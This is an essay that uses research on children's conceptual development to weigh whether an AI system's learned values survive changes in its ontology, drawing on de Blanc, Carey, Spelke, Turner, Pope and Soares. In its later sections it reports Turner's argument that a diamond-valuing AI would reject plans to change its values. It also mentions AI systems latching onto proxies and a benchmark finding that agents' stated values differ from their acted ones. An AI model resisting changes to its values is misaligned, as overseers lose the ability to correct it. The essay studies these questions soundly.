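# Children's conceptual development as evidence that values survive ontology change

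## Ontology change, values and conceptual change in childhood

Conceptual development is the growth, from infancy to adulthood, of the ideas a person uses to sort and explain the world, such as what counts as alive, what a mind is, what a number is, and what makes an act wrong. Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who dominated the field for much of the twentieth century, argued that children not only collect facts but also, at certain points, construct ideas they could not have had before. Many later researchers accept this claim but reject much of the rest of his work. On their account, a four-year-old and a ten-year-old can both say that a cat is alive and mean different things by it.

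The ten-year-old nonetheless seems to care about many of the things she cared about at four, such as her family, her pets and getting a fair share. Whether such values really survive when concepts change also interests researchers in artificial intelligence, because a learning machine may replace the terms it uses to describe the world, and its designers will have stated its goals in the old ones.

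Both groups need the concept of an ontology, which is the set of kinds of things, and relations between them, that a mind uses to describe the world. An everyday ontology includes people, dogs and coins, while a physicist's includes particles and fields. An ontology changes when the kinds themselves change, so a new opinion about which dogs bite doesn't change it.

### Goals that lose their objects

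Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called the machine's problem an ontological crisis. He uses "agent" for anything that acts to achieve a goal. The goal takes the form of a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every state of the world the agent can describe. An ontological crisis occurs when the agent adopts a better ontology but its utility function still refers to states or objects in the old one. The function may then be undefined for states in the new ontology, and the agent cannot plan until the function is repaired. De Blanc's example is an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, where temperature means the movement of atoms. A quantum ontology has no clearly bounded atoms and may not mention atoms at all.

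The computer engineer Wei Dai offered a more everyday example in 2012. A robot collects loose change around its owner's house, and both its model of the world and its goals are about ordinary objects. A prankster replaces the model with one from particle physics. The robot's utility function takes a list of objects with shapes and colours as input, so it returns an error when it receives particles instead. The robot crashes, even though the coins are still on the floor.

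An agent's goals could be defined over its raw perceptions, which no change of theory alters. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, because people who build agents want changes in the world, and a reward signal only stands in for those changes. He instead starts with the utility function U on the old ontology, O₀, and looks for a map φ that takes each state of the new ontology, O₁, to a probability distribution over states of O₀. The agent can then score a new state by translating it and applying U to the result, which makes U∘φ a utility function on O₁. A second map translates from O₀ to O₁, and together the two maps should let either model simulate the other. Translating a state, taking an action in the other model and translating the outcome back should give the same prediction as the first model gives directly. The two models should also give the same predictions about what the agent will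 perceive. A program searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch, which de Blanc measures by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.

He tried this on a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares, wants to stand on the rightmost, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that there are five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the ends to the ends and split the middle square of the five about evenly between the two inner squares of the old model. This preserved the goal, giving the right end a value of 1 and every other square 0. But the agent could recognise the right end by sight in both models. If it had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, the same map would have spread that goal over two squares,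 giving full value to the fourth of the five and about half value to the middle one.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it becomes unworkable for large ontologies. He ends by noting that people face ontological crises too, and suggests finding out what mental procedures they use to get through them. Dai guessed that adults mostly avoid such crises. They keep their everyday ontology of self, other people and inert matter, leave their values defined in its terms, and consult physics only when they need a better prediction. Dai also doubted that losing faith in God changes enough of the ontology to count as a severe crisis. Children are a harder test of whether values survive ontology change, because their everyday ontology is still unfinished.

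### Changing beliefs and changing concepts

A child who learns that penguins cannot fly revises a belief by connecting two concepts she already had, *penguin* and *fly*, in a new way. Carey, Zaitchik and Bascandziev (2015), in *Theories of development*, reserve the term conceptual change for cases where the concepts themselves change, so that the child can think something she could not have thought before.

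In practice, it can be hard to tell a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs. Susan Carey, the developmental psychologist behind much of this work, gives an example in *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults* (1988). Barbara Dosher doubted Carey's claim that preschoolers lack the adult concept of a baby animal, so she asked her four-year-old son whether pigeons have baby pigeons. He said yes and went on to dogs, cows and cats. When she asked about worms, he paused for a long time and answered that worms have "short worms". He explained that babies are small and helpless and need the bigger ones to look after them, whereas a small worm is about as capable as a large one. He said you could call short worms baby worms, but then you might as well talk about baby rocks. Carey concedes that the story alone could reflect only a different belief about worms. But the remark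 about rocks suggests a deeper difference, because being somebody's offspring seems to play no part in the boy's idea of a baby.

Differentiation is one form of conceptual change, in which a concept splits and the undivided parent drops out of use. Carey's historical example is heat and temperature, which combine differently. Two cups of water hold twice the heat of one cup at the same temperature, but mixing a cup at 80 degrees with a cup at 100 gives water at 90 degrees, not 180. The seventeenth-century experimenters of the Academy of Florence worked with a single concept that had features of both, which no later theory uses. By contrast, a two-year-old who learns to tell collies from poodles keeps the concept *dog*, so this is ordinary enrichment.

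In coalescence, children merge concepts they once kept separate. Preschoolers group animals with things that act and treat plants as inactive, more like rocks. By about age ten, they group both as *living things*, a category they didn't use in their earlier thinking. In a change of core, different features become central to a concept. Carey and Spelke (1996), in *Science and Core Knowledge*, report that children first identify an animal's species by its physical characteristics and later by its origins. They also describe a related shift in the concept of a person, from the model for everything that behaves to one animal among many.

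When such changes happen together across a group of connected concepts, the earlier and later systems become incommensurable, meaning that neither can express the concepts of the other. The term comes from the history of science, and Carey illustrates it with phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning bodies gave off. When Joseph Priestley wrote of "dephlogisticated air", a modern reader can often work out whether the gas was oxygen or oxygen-enriched air. But replacing his term with "oxygen" in some places and "enriched air" in others makes the text incoherent, since Priestley thought all dephlogisticated things shared an essential property. The same problem could arise for values. A wish to collect dephlogisticated things could be translated item by item, much as de Blanc's map translates states, but a modern chemist would still see no reason to want that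 assortment.

Carey claims only local incommensurability between children and adults. They share most concepts, which is why parents and four-year-olds can talk to each other, and why a psychologist can learn the child's usage and explain it to other adults. She also admits that she knows of no counterpart to "phlogiston" in preschoolers' vocabulary, meaning a word that an adult language cannot define at all. One objection is that children get their words from adults and so could hardly end up with a different system of concepts. Carey replies that children have to fit those words to the concepts they already have.

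Better evidence comes from people who gain facts without gaining the new concepts. In *Knowledge enrichment and conceptual change in folkbiology*, Johnson and Carey (1998) studied adults with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that impairs reasoning but largely spares language and the learning of facts. According to Carey and colleagues, the participants knew roughly as many facts as typical twelve-year-olds, but none showed the biological understanding that typical children reach at six. Typical children do gain the new concepts, but Johnson and Carey say that conceptual change takes years in an individual.

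### The statue and the grandfather

The example that bears most directly on values comes from Carey's daughter Eliza. As Carey and colleagues tell it, Eliza, aged three, said it was funny that statues are not alive but you can still see them. When her mother asked what was funny about it, Eliza answered that Grandpa was dead, "and that's sad, because we will never see him again." Carey explained that animals and plants are alive and so can die, whereas statues, tables and chairs were never alive and cannot. Eliza thought this over and agreed it was funny that tables and chairs are not alive and we can still see them.

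Eliza's puzzle makes sense if "not alive" is a single idea for her. Adults divide it into dead, inanimate, unreal and nonexistent. When Carey asked preschoolers for examples of things that are not alive, they named George Washington, their grandfathers, monsters, fairies and pictures, but not furniture. Eliza would then expect a statue that is not alive to have vanished from sight, as Grandpa has. Her mother's explanation depended on the distinction Eliza lacked, so it puzzled her further. Barrett and Behne (2005) point out that death is one of the few cases in which a thing crosses from one major kind to another, and that children struggle with it well into late childhood.

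Eliza's sadness therefore attaches to a concept that does not yet separate being dead from being absent. An adult separates them, and feels differently about a grandfather who has died than about one who has emigrated. When Eliza's concept splits, her sadness could go with death, with absence, or with some of each. As with the agent who wanted the third square, her old concept does not determine which.

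Carey's earlier account, in dated notes published in 1988, complicates this by placing the sadness at a different time. At two and a half, Eliza learned that her grandfather had died before she was born, and for several months she would bring up that he was dead and that this was sad because you couldn't talk to him. In the conversation about statues, more than a year later, she said only that Grandpa was dead and you couldn't see him. The later retelling seems to combine the two episodes. Eliza had also never met her grandfather, so some of the sadness may have come from how her mother told her about him. At about three and a half, after a shooting on television, she announced excitedly that the victim was dead and that she could tell because he wasn't moving.

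Eliza's sadness did not extend to everything her concept covered. She found statues and tables funny, and in no version of the story is she sad about them, although on Carey's analysis they fell under the same undivided concept as her grandfather. Plausibly, she was sad because she could not reach a particular person, and a child can be sad about that without any theory of death. If so, the coming conceptual change was less likely to alter her sadness than the concept itself. One child's remarks are limited evidence for this, but larger studies can look for the same pattern.

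### How much really changes

Some psychologists doubt that ordinary development includes much conceptual change. Elizabeth Spelke, who studies infants' knowledge experimentally, argued this in *Initial knowledge* (1994). Infants of three months already reason about hidden objects, people, number and space, and she proposed that later common sense grows by enrichment around this constant core. She gave three reasons why the core lasts. First, experience keeps confirming it, because it captures what is most reliably true of the things it describes. Second, people use the core principles to judge what those principles apply to, so they don't recognize exceptions. Someone who meets a lifelike figure driven by machinery concludes that it is a robot, and keeps the principle that persons choose their actions. Third, people resist giving up their central ideas, which makes radical conceptual change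 rare even among scientists.

These are good reasons to expect stability in the concepts of object and person. They are weaker for the concept of life, because infants, as Spelke herself notes, seem to have no systematic knowledge of plants, and so no core system to enrich. In their joint paper, Carey and Spelke agreed that core systems gain detail but are never revised. They also agreed that children rebuild their theory of biology between the ages of about four and ten and their theory of matter between about six and twelve, and that they construct new concepts of number. They thought children's growing understanding of other minds was most likely enrichment of a core system.

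Others would draw the boundary between the innate core and later learning differently. Carey (2011), in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, accepts that infants have innate concepts of objects, agents and number, but argues against Jerry Fodor, Steven Pinker and others that development also produces systems more powerful than the ones it started from. Alison Gopnik (2011), in *A unified account of abstract structure and conceptual change*, sees no need for a sharp break between the two, because the same principles can account for both. Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, want more innate structure than Spelke allows. Spelke (2024) now holds, in *Précis of What Babies Know*, that six core systems (for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry) operate unconsciously and unchanged throughout life, while children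 learn new concepts that build on them. The psychologists Liu and Xu have objected that preschoolers readily adopt beliefs that contradict the core. Spelke (2024), in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, answers that explicit beliefs can vary freely while the core beneath them stays the same.

If children's concepts never change deeply, there is no ontology change for their values to survive, and a child who goes on caring about the same things has done nothing that de Blanc's agent could learn from. On the view that Carey and Spelke share, whether a value has to survive ontology change depends on the value. Affection for other people may rest on concepts that stay constant from infancy, while concern for plants, or a wish to divide sweets into exactly equal piles, rests on concepts that children have to build. The values themselves may not belong to the innate core. In her response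 to the commentaries, Spelke argues that moral evaluation probably emerges through learning.

### What counts as a value

A value here is a lasting disposition to care about something for its own sake. A momentary desire for a biscuit is not a value because it does not last, and a child who is kind to her brother only to get a sticker does not care about his welfare for its own sake. Researchers cannot observe values directly, so they infer them from what children feel, what they judge to be right or wrong, and what they do.

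These measures can disagree. A child may say that everyone should get the same, keep three of the four sweets, and feel bad about it afterwards. Each measure also has weaknesses. Six-month-old infants tend to reach for a puppet that has helped another puppet up a hill, and some researchers take this as a sign that they like helpers. Spelke thinks they may instead be curious about the helper, since it ended a run of failed attempts and made something new possible. Researchers can give AI systems the same items in two formats and compare the results. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, did this with four models, and their value profiles in multiple-choice answers differed markedly from those they showed when carrying out tasks.

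With children, the comparison has to span years, and the easiest measure to use changes over that time because infants cannot report a judgement, while ten-year-olds can explain theirs at length. A study that compared a three-year-old's tears with the same child's opinions at ten could find a change, or miss one, only because it had switched from measuring feelings to measuring judgements.

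## The argument from human development

Some AI researchers think that children routinely get through the kind of crisis de Blanc described, and that learning machines might get through it for the same reasons. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Children's ontologies change deeply as they grow up.
2. Some of the things children care about come through those changes.
3. These values come through because of how children learn, and AI systems learn in a similar way.
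4. Therefore, a change of ontology need not destroy the values that an AI system has learned.

The first premise needs evidence of conceptual change, such as the splitting of *not alive*, and not just of new facts.

Showing that a value survived the change is harder. Researchers have to find the same value before and after the change, and the value must have depended on the concepts that changed. Affection for other people, for example, may not depend on them. Researchers also have to rule out that parents or teachers instilled the value again using the new concepts.

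The claim about causes needs the most support. Children have innate brain circuits for reward and distress, which are central to a rival account by the researcher Steven Byrnes. Adults also correct children for years. If either the circuits or the correction keeps children's values steady, children are a poor guide to machines that lack it.

### Starting from people

In July 2022, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed research based on the human case in *Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment*. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. One standard puzzle is how to make a machine care about actual diamonds rather than pictures of them or a high reading on a diamond counter. People routinely care about real objects, so Turner and Pope urge researchers to find out how this happens before theorising about ideal agents.

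The best-known ideal agent is AIXI, a mathematical description of a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power. Turner has imagined a version that values diamond. It takes its fifty most probable theories of the world, looks in each for the arrangement of atoms that makes up a diamond, and adds up what it finds. If the evidence leads it to favor physical theories without atoms, it finds no diamond in any of them. Every plan then scores zero, so it has no reason to prefer one to another. Turner observes that physicists don't stop caring about their friends when they learn quantum mechanics.

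Turner and Pope look to the human case for a mechanism, and say they are not simply extrapolating from people to machines. Whether an AI system has the same mechanism is a separate question. Pope also has a more ambitious hope, which he explained in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan. If you want to copy a painting and don't know which of its features matter, he said, you may do better to hire a painter than to take a photograph. The photograph will match the colours more exactly, but the painter will also reproduce some of the texture and the smell of the paint. Pope thinks human values have features that nobody has yet noticed, and that an AI system is more likely to acquire them if it forms its values by the same process as people.

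This plan depends on human and machine learning being alike. Pope told Filan that both consist mostly of prediction, with a smaller amount of learning from reward. The brain predicts its next sensory input, and a language model predicts the next piece of text. He also cited studies that recorded people's brain activity while they processed language and compared it with the internal activity of language models given the same text. A simple linear formula could predict much of the brain activity from the model's activity, but it did far worse when the model was untrained.

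But similar representations of language are only indirect evidence about values. A machine could represent the word "grandfather" much as a person does and feel nothing about grandfathers. Filan raised the related difficulty that children and language models learn from very different data, when Pope himself holds that training data largely determines how a system generalises. Pope agreed that some parts would turn out quite different, and noted that nobody raises children by having them predict the next word of academic papers.

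### Many ontologies at once

Turner (2022) argued in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* that evolution could not have given people a special procedure for repairing their values when their ontology changes. Genes can specify a circuit that responds to cute faces, because signals from the eye arrive at predictable places in the brain. But a learned concept such as *death* forms during a person's lifetime, in a cortex that Turner thinks starts out mostly random, so genes cannot predict where it will be. People blind from birth, for example, organise their cortex very differently from sighted people. On this argument, genes could not specify a circuit that detects when a child learns that animals consist of cells and adjusts her affections to suit. Turner put the chance that genes have direct access to several such mental events at about 3 per cent. A later reviewer of the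 post thought this far too low, arguing that newer brain areas learn partly by predicting signals from older ones, such as those for fear, which ties learned concepts to innate circuits from the start. Turner asked in reply for evidence that the link extends to abstract concepts.

If there is no special procedure, something more ordinary must explain why people usually cope. In a comment under Turner's post, Pope suggested that a learner never has a single ontology but something like a continuous spread of overlapping ones, and uses different ones in different situations. A small child may think of the family dog as a warm thing to lean on, as somebody with a name, as an animal that gets hungry and as a member of the household. Her affection has to work under all these descriptions, so she learns to carry it from one to another years before she hears about cells. When she does learn about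 cells, they give her one more description of the dog, which she will seldom use because it doesn't help her look after it. Pope thinks evolution did nothing special to bring this about and expects many other kinds of learner to end up equally robust.

The proposal conflates two ways a value can last. If the girl still thinks of her dog as a dog and thinks about cells only in biology lessons, the old concept coexists with the new one and her affection doesn't have to transfer, which is close to Dai's guess about adults. If her affection does extend to the new description because she has practice in extending it to others, then it has persisted through a change. Only the second way would help an agent whose old concepts are gone. Cells are also an easy case, because learning about them adds a level of detail beneath the concept of an animal, whereas in the changes that interest Carey an old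 concept drops out of use.

If Pope's account is extended to these harder changes, it predicts that a value should survive the loss of one concept if it is tied to many others, but be fragile if it depends on that concept alone. Eliza's sadness about her grandfather fits, since it seems to have been about him in particular as well as the idea of being not alive. A preschooler's concern for living things in general would be more fragile. Pope's comment offers no developmental evidence for or against this prediction.

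A learner with many concepts also has more ways to attach a value to the wrong one. Pope told Filan that a language model can have a sound concept of one sentence implying another, yet after further training to judge implication, it can rely on whether the sentences share words. Similarly, a child who is kind to the dog might care about its welfare, its softness, or her mother's approval. These motives would produce the same behaviour until the dog was no longer pleasant to pet or her mother left the room.

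### What one success can show

One person who kept a value while rebuilding their ontology is an existence proof, which is enough to refute the claim that no learner could do so. It doesn't show that the next learner will probably succeed.

Billions of people share one basic design, with the same reward circuits, a similar body and a long childhood among other people, so they are not independent trials from which to estimate a probability. Laplace's rule of succession shows how much this matters. After *s* successes in *n* trials, with no other information, the rule gives a chance of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next trial will succeed. A billion successes in a billion independent trials would make another success nearly certain. If all of humanity counts as a single successful trial, the chance is 2/3, compared with 1/2 before any trial. Even 2/3 is too high for AI systems, because the rule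 assumes that the next trial is of the same kind as the last.

Pope's partial answer is that people are less uniform than this suggests. Blind people learn from very different data, and evolution is unlikely to have adapted the brain to blindness, yet their morals are much like everyone else's. He told Filan that people who have had only one hemisphere of the brain since shortly after birth also behave almost normally. These cases suggest that human values don't depend on fine details of the senses or the cortex. But the rival explanations rely on other features, such as innate circuits for reward and distress and growing up with parents, and blind people have these too.

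Another difficulty is that the people who judge whether human values survived are the ones who ended up with them. Eliza would probably think as an adult that she had been sad about the right thing all along, whether her sadness ended up attached to death or to absence. If people would say their values survived no matter what happened, their reports are no evidence that anything did. This is a strong reason to measure values in childhood instead of asking adults to remember them.

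The comments on Nate Soares's *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, an essay critical of Turner's work, include an exchange about birth rates that illustrates the problem. One commenter asked whether humans would stop having children as they became smarter and more powerful, expecting the answer to be no. Another replied that people with more education and income already have fewer children, and that they spend the money on themselves, use contraception or keep pets. A few, the second commenter added, have extended their dislike of suffering into the view that all life should end. The same commenter attributed part of the decline to people leaving religions that encourage large families, which is a change in what they believe the world contains. Their childless descendants may not feel that they have lost anything, though a devout great-grandmother might see this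 as the loss of a central value.

### Care between equals

A commenter on Turner and Pope's post objected that people may care about one another only because they have roughly equal power. On this view, kindness is useful when everybody needs allies, and a machine much stronger than everyone around it would have no such reason to be kind. Although the objection isn't about ontology, it applies especially to evidence from childhood, because children rebuild their concepts while they are weaker than nearly everyone they know and depend on other people's goodwill. Their development cannot show what happens to a learner that goes through the same changes with nobody to fear.

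Pope replied with a comparison to bird flight. Flight presumably evolved because it helped birds feed and escape predators, but a wing works by aerodynamics, which also holds up aeroplanes that need to do neither. In the same way, equal power could explain why evolution favoured people who care about others without being part of what makes any particular person care. He also pointed out that if some people stay kind when they gain power over others and some don't, researchers can look for what made the difference.

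The comparison shows that the reason a trait evolved can be separate from how it works, but whether that is true here is an empirical question. People may learn to be considerate partly by noticing who can retaliate, in which case equal power would be part of the mechanism. A commenter on Soares's essay suggested instead that concern for others gains influence in whole societies because it moves people to join collective efforts that purely selfish people stay out of. That might explain how kindness survives among millions of people, but it is less reassuring about a single machine that can act alone.

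### Possible or normal

The weak version of the argument from human development is that at least one kind of learner can keep some of its values through a deep change of ontology. A single well-documented human case would establish this. The strong version is that learners keep their values through such changes by default, and lose one only if something unusual goes wrong.

Pope comes close to the strong version in his comment, where he calls robustness to such changes "strongly convergent across many types of learning processes". In the interview he drew a weaker conclusion from the human case. He said people show that an approach based on prediction and reward is not doomed from the start, but they don't show much more than that, because "some humans are evil" and any theory that fits people has to allow for them. The rest of his optimism comes from evidence about artificial networks.

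Turner's own attempt to describe a machine that keeps its values depends on many things going right. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, he imagines an AI system that receives a reward whenever it gets near a diamond, first by walking up to one and later by winning at chess or solving mazes with a diamond at the end. The system develops more advanced concepts as it becomes more intelligent, but each reward strengthens the decisions it made with its early concept of a diamond, so the newer concepts have little chance to take over. The value lasts in this story because training keeps reinforcing it, so the story doesn't show that the value would survive without that help. Turner also grants that AI systems won't share people's inductive biases, the tendencies that lead a learner towards some solutions over others, and he lists "catastrophic ontological shift" among his open questions.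 A system that has thought of itself as a robot might discover that it is a program running across a warehouse of computers, and it is unclear what being near a diamond would then mean to it.

Soares doubts that such a system would still want diamonds once it began to examine its own motives. By then it would have picked up many other desires, such as a liking for glittering things or cut stones, and small differences in how it settled conflicts between them could decide which ones lasted. Turner answers that a system which mainly wants diamonds will reject any plan to change its values, because it can foresee that the plan would lead to fewer diamonds. This reply is reasonable for deliberate changes but works less well for a change of ontology, because the system can compare plans by how many diamonds they produce only if it can still tell what a diamond is.

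The number of changes matters too. *Sharp left turn discourse an opinionated review* raises, as part of a pessimistic argument, the question of whether a motivation to be obedient or helpful would survive in a mind that keeps revising its ontology and ideas. A child rebuilds her theory of biology only once, and most of her other concepts stay in place while she does it.

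## Telling a value that persisted from one that was relearned

A girl who loves her dog at four and at ten may not have loved him continuously, because three different histories could produce the same ten-year-old. When she rebuilt her idea of an animal, her affection could have carried over, or it could have faded until she grew to love him again because he was good company. She may also have kept her old idea of him for daily life, so that her affection never had to carry over to the new one.

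### A model of the girl and her dog

Suppose that the worth of a thing x to the girl is

V(x) = w·φ(x)

where φ(x) lists the features of x under her current concepts, and w lists the weight she gives to each feature. To find the worth of x, multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results.

At age four, she values things by two features, *active* and *family*, with weights w = (4, 2). The dog has both, so φ(dog) = (1, 1) and V(dog) = 4 + 2 = 6. A robot vacuum is active but isn't family, so it is worth 4. The tree in the garden is neither, so it is worth 0.

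By ten, her concept *active* has split into *living* and *moves by itself*, so her new list of features, φ′, has three entries. The dog is now (1, 1, 1), the cleaner (0, 1, 0) and the tree (1, 0, 0). Her old weights, w, are two numbers, so w·φ′(x) is undefined, much as Dai's coin-collecting robot could not assign a value to a list of particles. She needs new weights, w′, and there are four ways this can turn out.

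If the value persisted, the old weight of 4 passed to the features that replaced *active* before anyone rewarded or taught her again. All of it could have gone to *living* or to *moves by itself*, or the two could have split it, so w′ = (a, 4 − a, 2) for some a between 0 and 4. The dog is worth 6 whatever a is, while the tree is worth a and the vacuum cleaner 4 − a. A researcher therefore can't tell from her love for the dog where the weight went, and has to ask about things that the new concepts separate, such as trees and vacuum cleaners.

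In relearning, the new features start with no weight and the dog's worth drops to 2. Playing with him, or a parent's approval, then builds up their weight. If each month closes half of the remaining gap to 6, his worth rises from 2 to 4, then 5, then 5.5, and passes 5.9 after six months. A researcher who visits the child at four and again at ten will record a 6 both times. In intermediate cases, part of the weight carries over and experience supplies the rest.

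In coexistence, she keeps φ and w for everyday life and uses φ′ only when she needs biology. The dog is still worth 6 and the vacuum cleaner 4, because her affection didn't have to change. In outright replacement, the 4 points disappear for good and an unrelated concern takes their place. For example, if she now gives cleanliness a weight of 3, a muddy dog stays at 2 and a spotless vacuum cleaner scores 3.

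The model is crude, since people's values may not add up feature by feature. But it shows why a change in a child's behaviour is hard to interpret, because behaviour reflects V and doesn't show w and φ separately. If the girl stops patting the vacuum cleaner, she may care less about active things, or she may care just as much but no longer think of the cleaner as one. To tell these apart, researchers have to test her concepts separately from her values.

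### Designs that could separate the outcomes

The most direct method is to follow the same children over time and test both their concepts and their values. The tests must be frequent, because the dip in the example would be over within a few months. Even then, a dip might have another cause, since children also start school and make new friends in the years when they revise their understanding of biology.

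To test whether a value persisted or was relearned, researchers can teach the concept to randomly chosen children and watch the value, as they have done with theory-of-mind training. If children who learn that trees are living things begin to care about trees at once, without being praised for it, their concern for animals probably carried over. The lesson might also suggest that adults think trees matter, so the other children would need an equally enthusiastic lesson about trees without the new concept.

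Children in different cultures learn some concepts at different ages or in a different order, as studies of counting show. If a form of concern appears soon after a particular concept in each culture, even though the ages differ, the concept is a more likely cause than age. However, a culture that teaches a concept early may also teach the matching value early.

Some people may have a value without the concept that seems to support it. If the adults with Williams syndrome in Johnson and Carey's study, who had not revised their childhood understanding of biology, love their dogs as much as anyone does, that love doesn't require the revised understanding. People who gain a concept and then lose it provide another test, because a value that had come to depend on the concept should weaken when the concept is lost.

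Finally, researchers can measure how quickly a value returns. People usually relearn a forgotten list of words faster than they first learned it, which shows that some memory of it remained. Similarly, a value that returns much faster than it first formed was probably never lost completely.

| Design | Persistence | Relearning | Coexistence | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the same children often | Value stays level while the concept changes | Value dips and returns | Value stays level and keeps its old objects | Value falls for good and another grows |
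| Teach only the concept | Value moves to the new categories at once | Value weakens until reward or teaching restores it | Value stays with the old categories | Value weakens and doesn't return |
| Compare cultures | Value changes its objects soon after the concept arrives | Value changes its objects when adults teach it | Value keeps its objects whenever the concept arrives | Value ends soon after the concept arrives |
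| Test people who lose the new concept | Value weakens | Value weakens | Value survives in its early form | Old value stays lost |
| Time the recovery | No dip | Slow return, unless some weight survived | No dip | No return |

Children are poor at reporting their own earlier states of mind, so asking older children what they used to care about would be much quicker but may be unreliable. In 1988, Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington showed children a sweet box that turned out to contain pencils, then asked what they had thought was inside before it was opened. Many three-year-olds said pencils, although they had expected sweets only moments earlier. Older children were much more likely to remember their mistake. The experiment tested beliefs, and children may remember their past wishes better. Still, a child who can't report what she believed a few minutes ago is unlikely to report accurately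 what she valued last year, especially if she would have to describe it in concepts she no longer uses.

### Averages, rank order and changing tests

Suppose Anna's concern for animals falls from 6 to 2 between the ages of four and ten, while Ben's rises from 2 to 6. Their average is 4 at both ages, although neither child's value stayed the same. A survey that compares a group of four-year-olds with a different group of ten-year-olds is even weaker evidence, because it measures each child only once.

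In *Children's personal values and their behavior in the classroom*, Scholz-Kuhn, Makarova and colleagues (2025) had teachers rate the behaviour of 1,342 Swiss children, nearly seven years old on average, four times at intervals of a few months. Individual children's behaviour changed slightly, but the class averages stayed flat. The researchers suggest that changes in different children may have cancelled out, and they warn against reading much into changes this small.

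Rank-order stability avoids the problem because it measures whether the children who scored highest at one age also score highest later. Researchers calculate it as a correlation, which is 1 if the early scores predict the later ones perfectly and 0 if they don't predict them at all. Anna and Ben swapped places, so their correlation is −1. If every child's concern had fallen by three points, the correlation would be 1 even though they all cared less.

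A high correlation is therefore better evidence of continuity within children than a stable average, but it doesn't rule out relearning. Parents who encouraged kindness when their daughter was four probably still do so when she is ten, and could restore the value whenever it weakened. The correlation also can't show whether a value that everyone shares has persisted. If all children love their parents about equally, the small differences between their scores will be mostly noise, and the correlation will be close to 0 even if that love persists.

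The same test can also measure different things at different ages. In the model, a child's answer to a question about "helping others" depends on both her weights and φ, the features she thinks helping has. Döring, Daniel and Knafo-Noam (2015), in *Value Development from Middle Childhood to Early Adulthood*, suggest that young children may hold a more concrete precursor of adult values, tied to particular actions. Misgav, Chomsky and Daniel (2023), in *Children's understanding of values as mental concepts*, interviewed 299 children at about age seven and again about eight months later. They found that the children increasingly described values in terms of what goes on in people's minds. A child might give helping the same high score in both interviews but think of carrying a bag in the first and of wanting somebody to be happy in the second.

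Researchers can look for such shifts by checking how a child's answers fit together. Someone who values obedience, for example, usually gives less importance to independence. According to *Development of Intra-Individual Value Structures in Middle-Childhood*, children's answers fitted the expected pattern better at nine and ten than at younger or older ages. It is therefore risky to treat a difference between scores at six and at ten as simply a change in how much children care about a value.

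### What long-term studies have found

*Consistency and Development of Prosocial Dispositions* (Eisenberg, Guthrie and colleagues, 1999), the longest of these studies, began with 37 preschoolers in three classes and followed 32 of them into their twenties. Observers watched each child at the age of four or five for at least 70 two-minute periods, noting when the child shared something or helped somebody and whether another child had asked for it. Over the next 19 years, the researchers gave the same people chances to donate money or do a favour, and collected reports from them, their mothers and their friends.

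Only spontaneous sharing predicted much about the children later in life. Children who gave up a toy without being asked tended to donate more of their earnings to poor children some years later. As young adults, they described themselves as more considerate, and their friends described them as more sympathetic. Sharing on request and spontaneous helping predicted these outcomes no better than chance. Eisenberg and colleagues had expected this difference because children who share a toy unasked give up something of their own, whereas they may hand over a dropped crayon or give in to a demand without any concern for the other child.

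This is some of the best evidence that an early disposition to care about others can last, but it comes from few observations of few people. The average child shared spontaneously about once in every 87 minutes of observation, so most scores rested on at most two or three acts of sharing. With only 32 people, a correlation of .40 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about .06 and .66. The researchers also tested many correlations and counted some that were only marginally significant. Sharing predicted friends' ratings of the adult's sympathy, but usually didn't predict their ratings of how considerate or responsible the adult was.

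The children's moral reasoning changed as they grew up. Eisenberg, Carlo and colleagues (1995), in *Prosocial Development in Late Adolescence*, found that appeals to other people's needs became more common until middle childhood or early adolescence and then declined. Preschoolers who shared more also referred more to others' needs at the time, but their early sharing generally didn't predict how advanced their reasoning later became. Their sympathy seems to have been more durable than the reasons they gave for it. We would expect this if the value persisted, although a change in the reasons people give is a weaker change than one in their concepts.

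The study can't exclude relearning either. Eisenberg and colleagues name both inherited temperament and a steady upbringing as likely sources of the stability. They cite other research in which the parenting children received at age five predicted their empathy at 31.

More recent studies use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme, which arranges ten basic values in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones opposite. Caring about other people's welfare, for example, lies opposite achievement and power. Young children can take a picture-based test of these values, in which they sort drawings of a character's actions by how important each action is to them.

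Average scores on this test change quickly. Scholz-Kuhn and colleagues found that the Swiss children's score for achievement and power fell from −0.38 to −0.79 over the four rounds, while their score for caring about others rose from 0.42 to 0.58. The scores are relative because the children rank the pictures, so a child who came to care more about everything would appear not to have changed. The direction of change also differs between studies. Cieciuch, Davidov and Algesheimer (2016), in *The Stability and Change of Value Structure and Priorities in Childhood*, gave the picture test to 801 Polish children three times, a year apart. According to Döring and colleagues' summary of the results, concern for others became less important during middle childhood, while achievement and power became more important.

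The findings on rank order are more regular. In the Polish study, individual children's values became more stable between the ages of seven and eleven. Daniel, Misgav and Chomsky, in *Middle childhood development in personal values*, tested 298 children every year for four years from the age of seven. Rank-order stability again rose with age, and it fell as the time between tests grew longer. Stability is still far from complete in the late teens. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* followed 465 students from 15 to 18 and reports correlations between .30 and .56 over three years, so an early score accounts for roughly 9 to 31 per cent of the later differences between students.

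Some of this instability is noise in the test. Döring and colleagues report correlations between .75 and .87 when adults take a values questionnaire twice within two months. Adults' values probably change little in that time. Dividing the teenagers' correlations by .8 to allow for similar noise gives a range of about .4 to .7. This rough correction suggests that teenagers' values keep much of their order but still change substantially.

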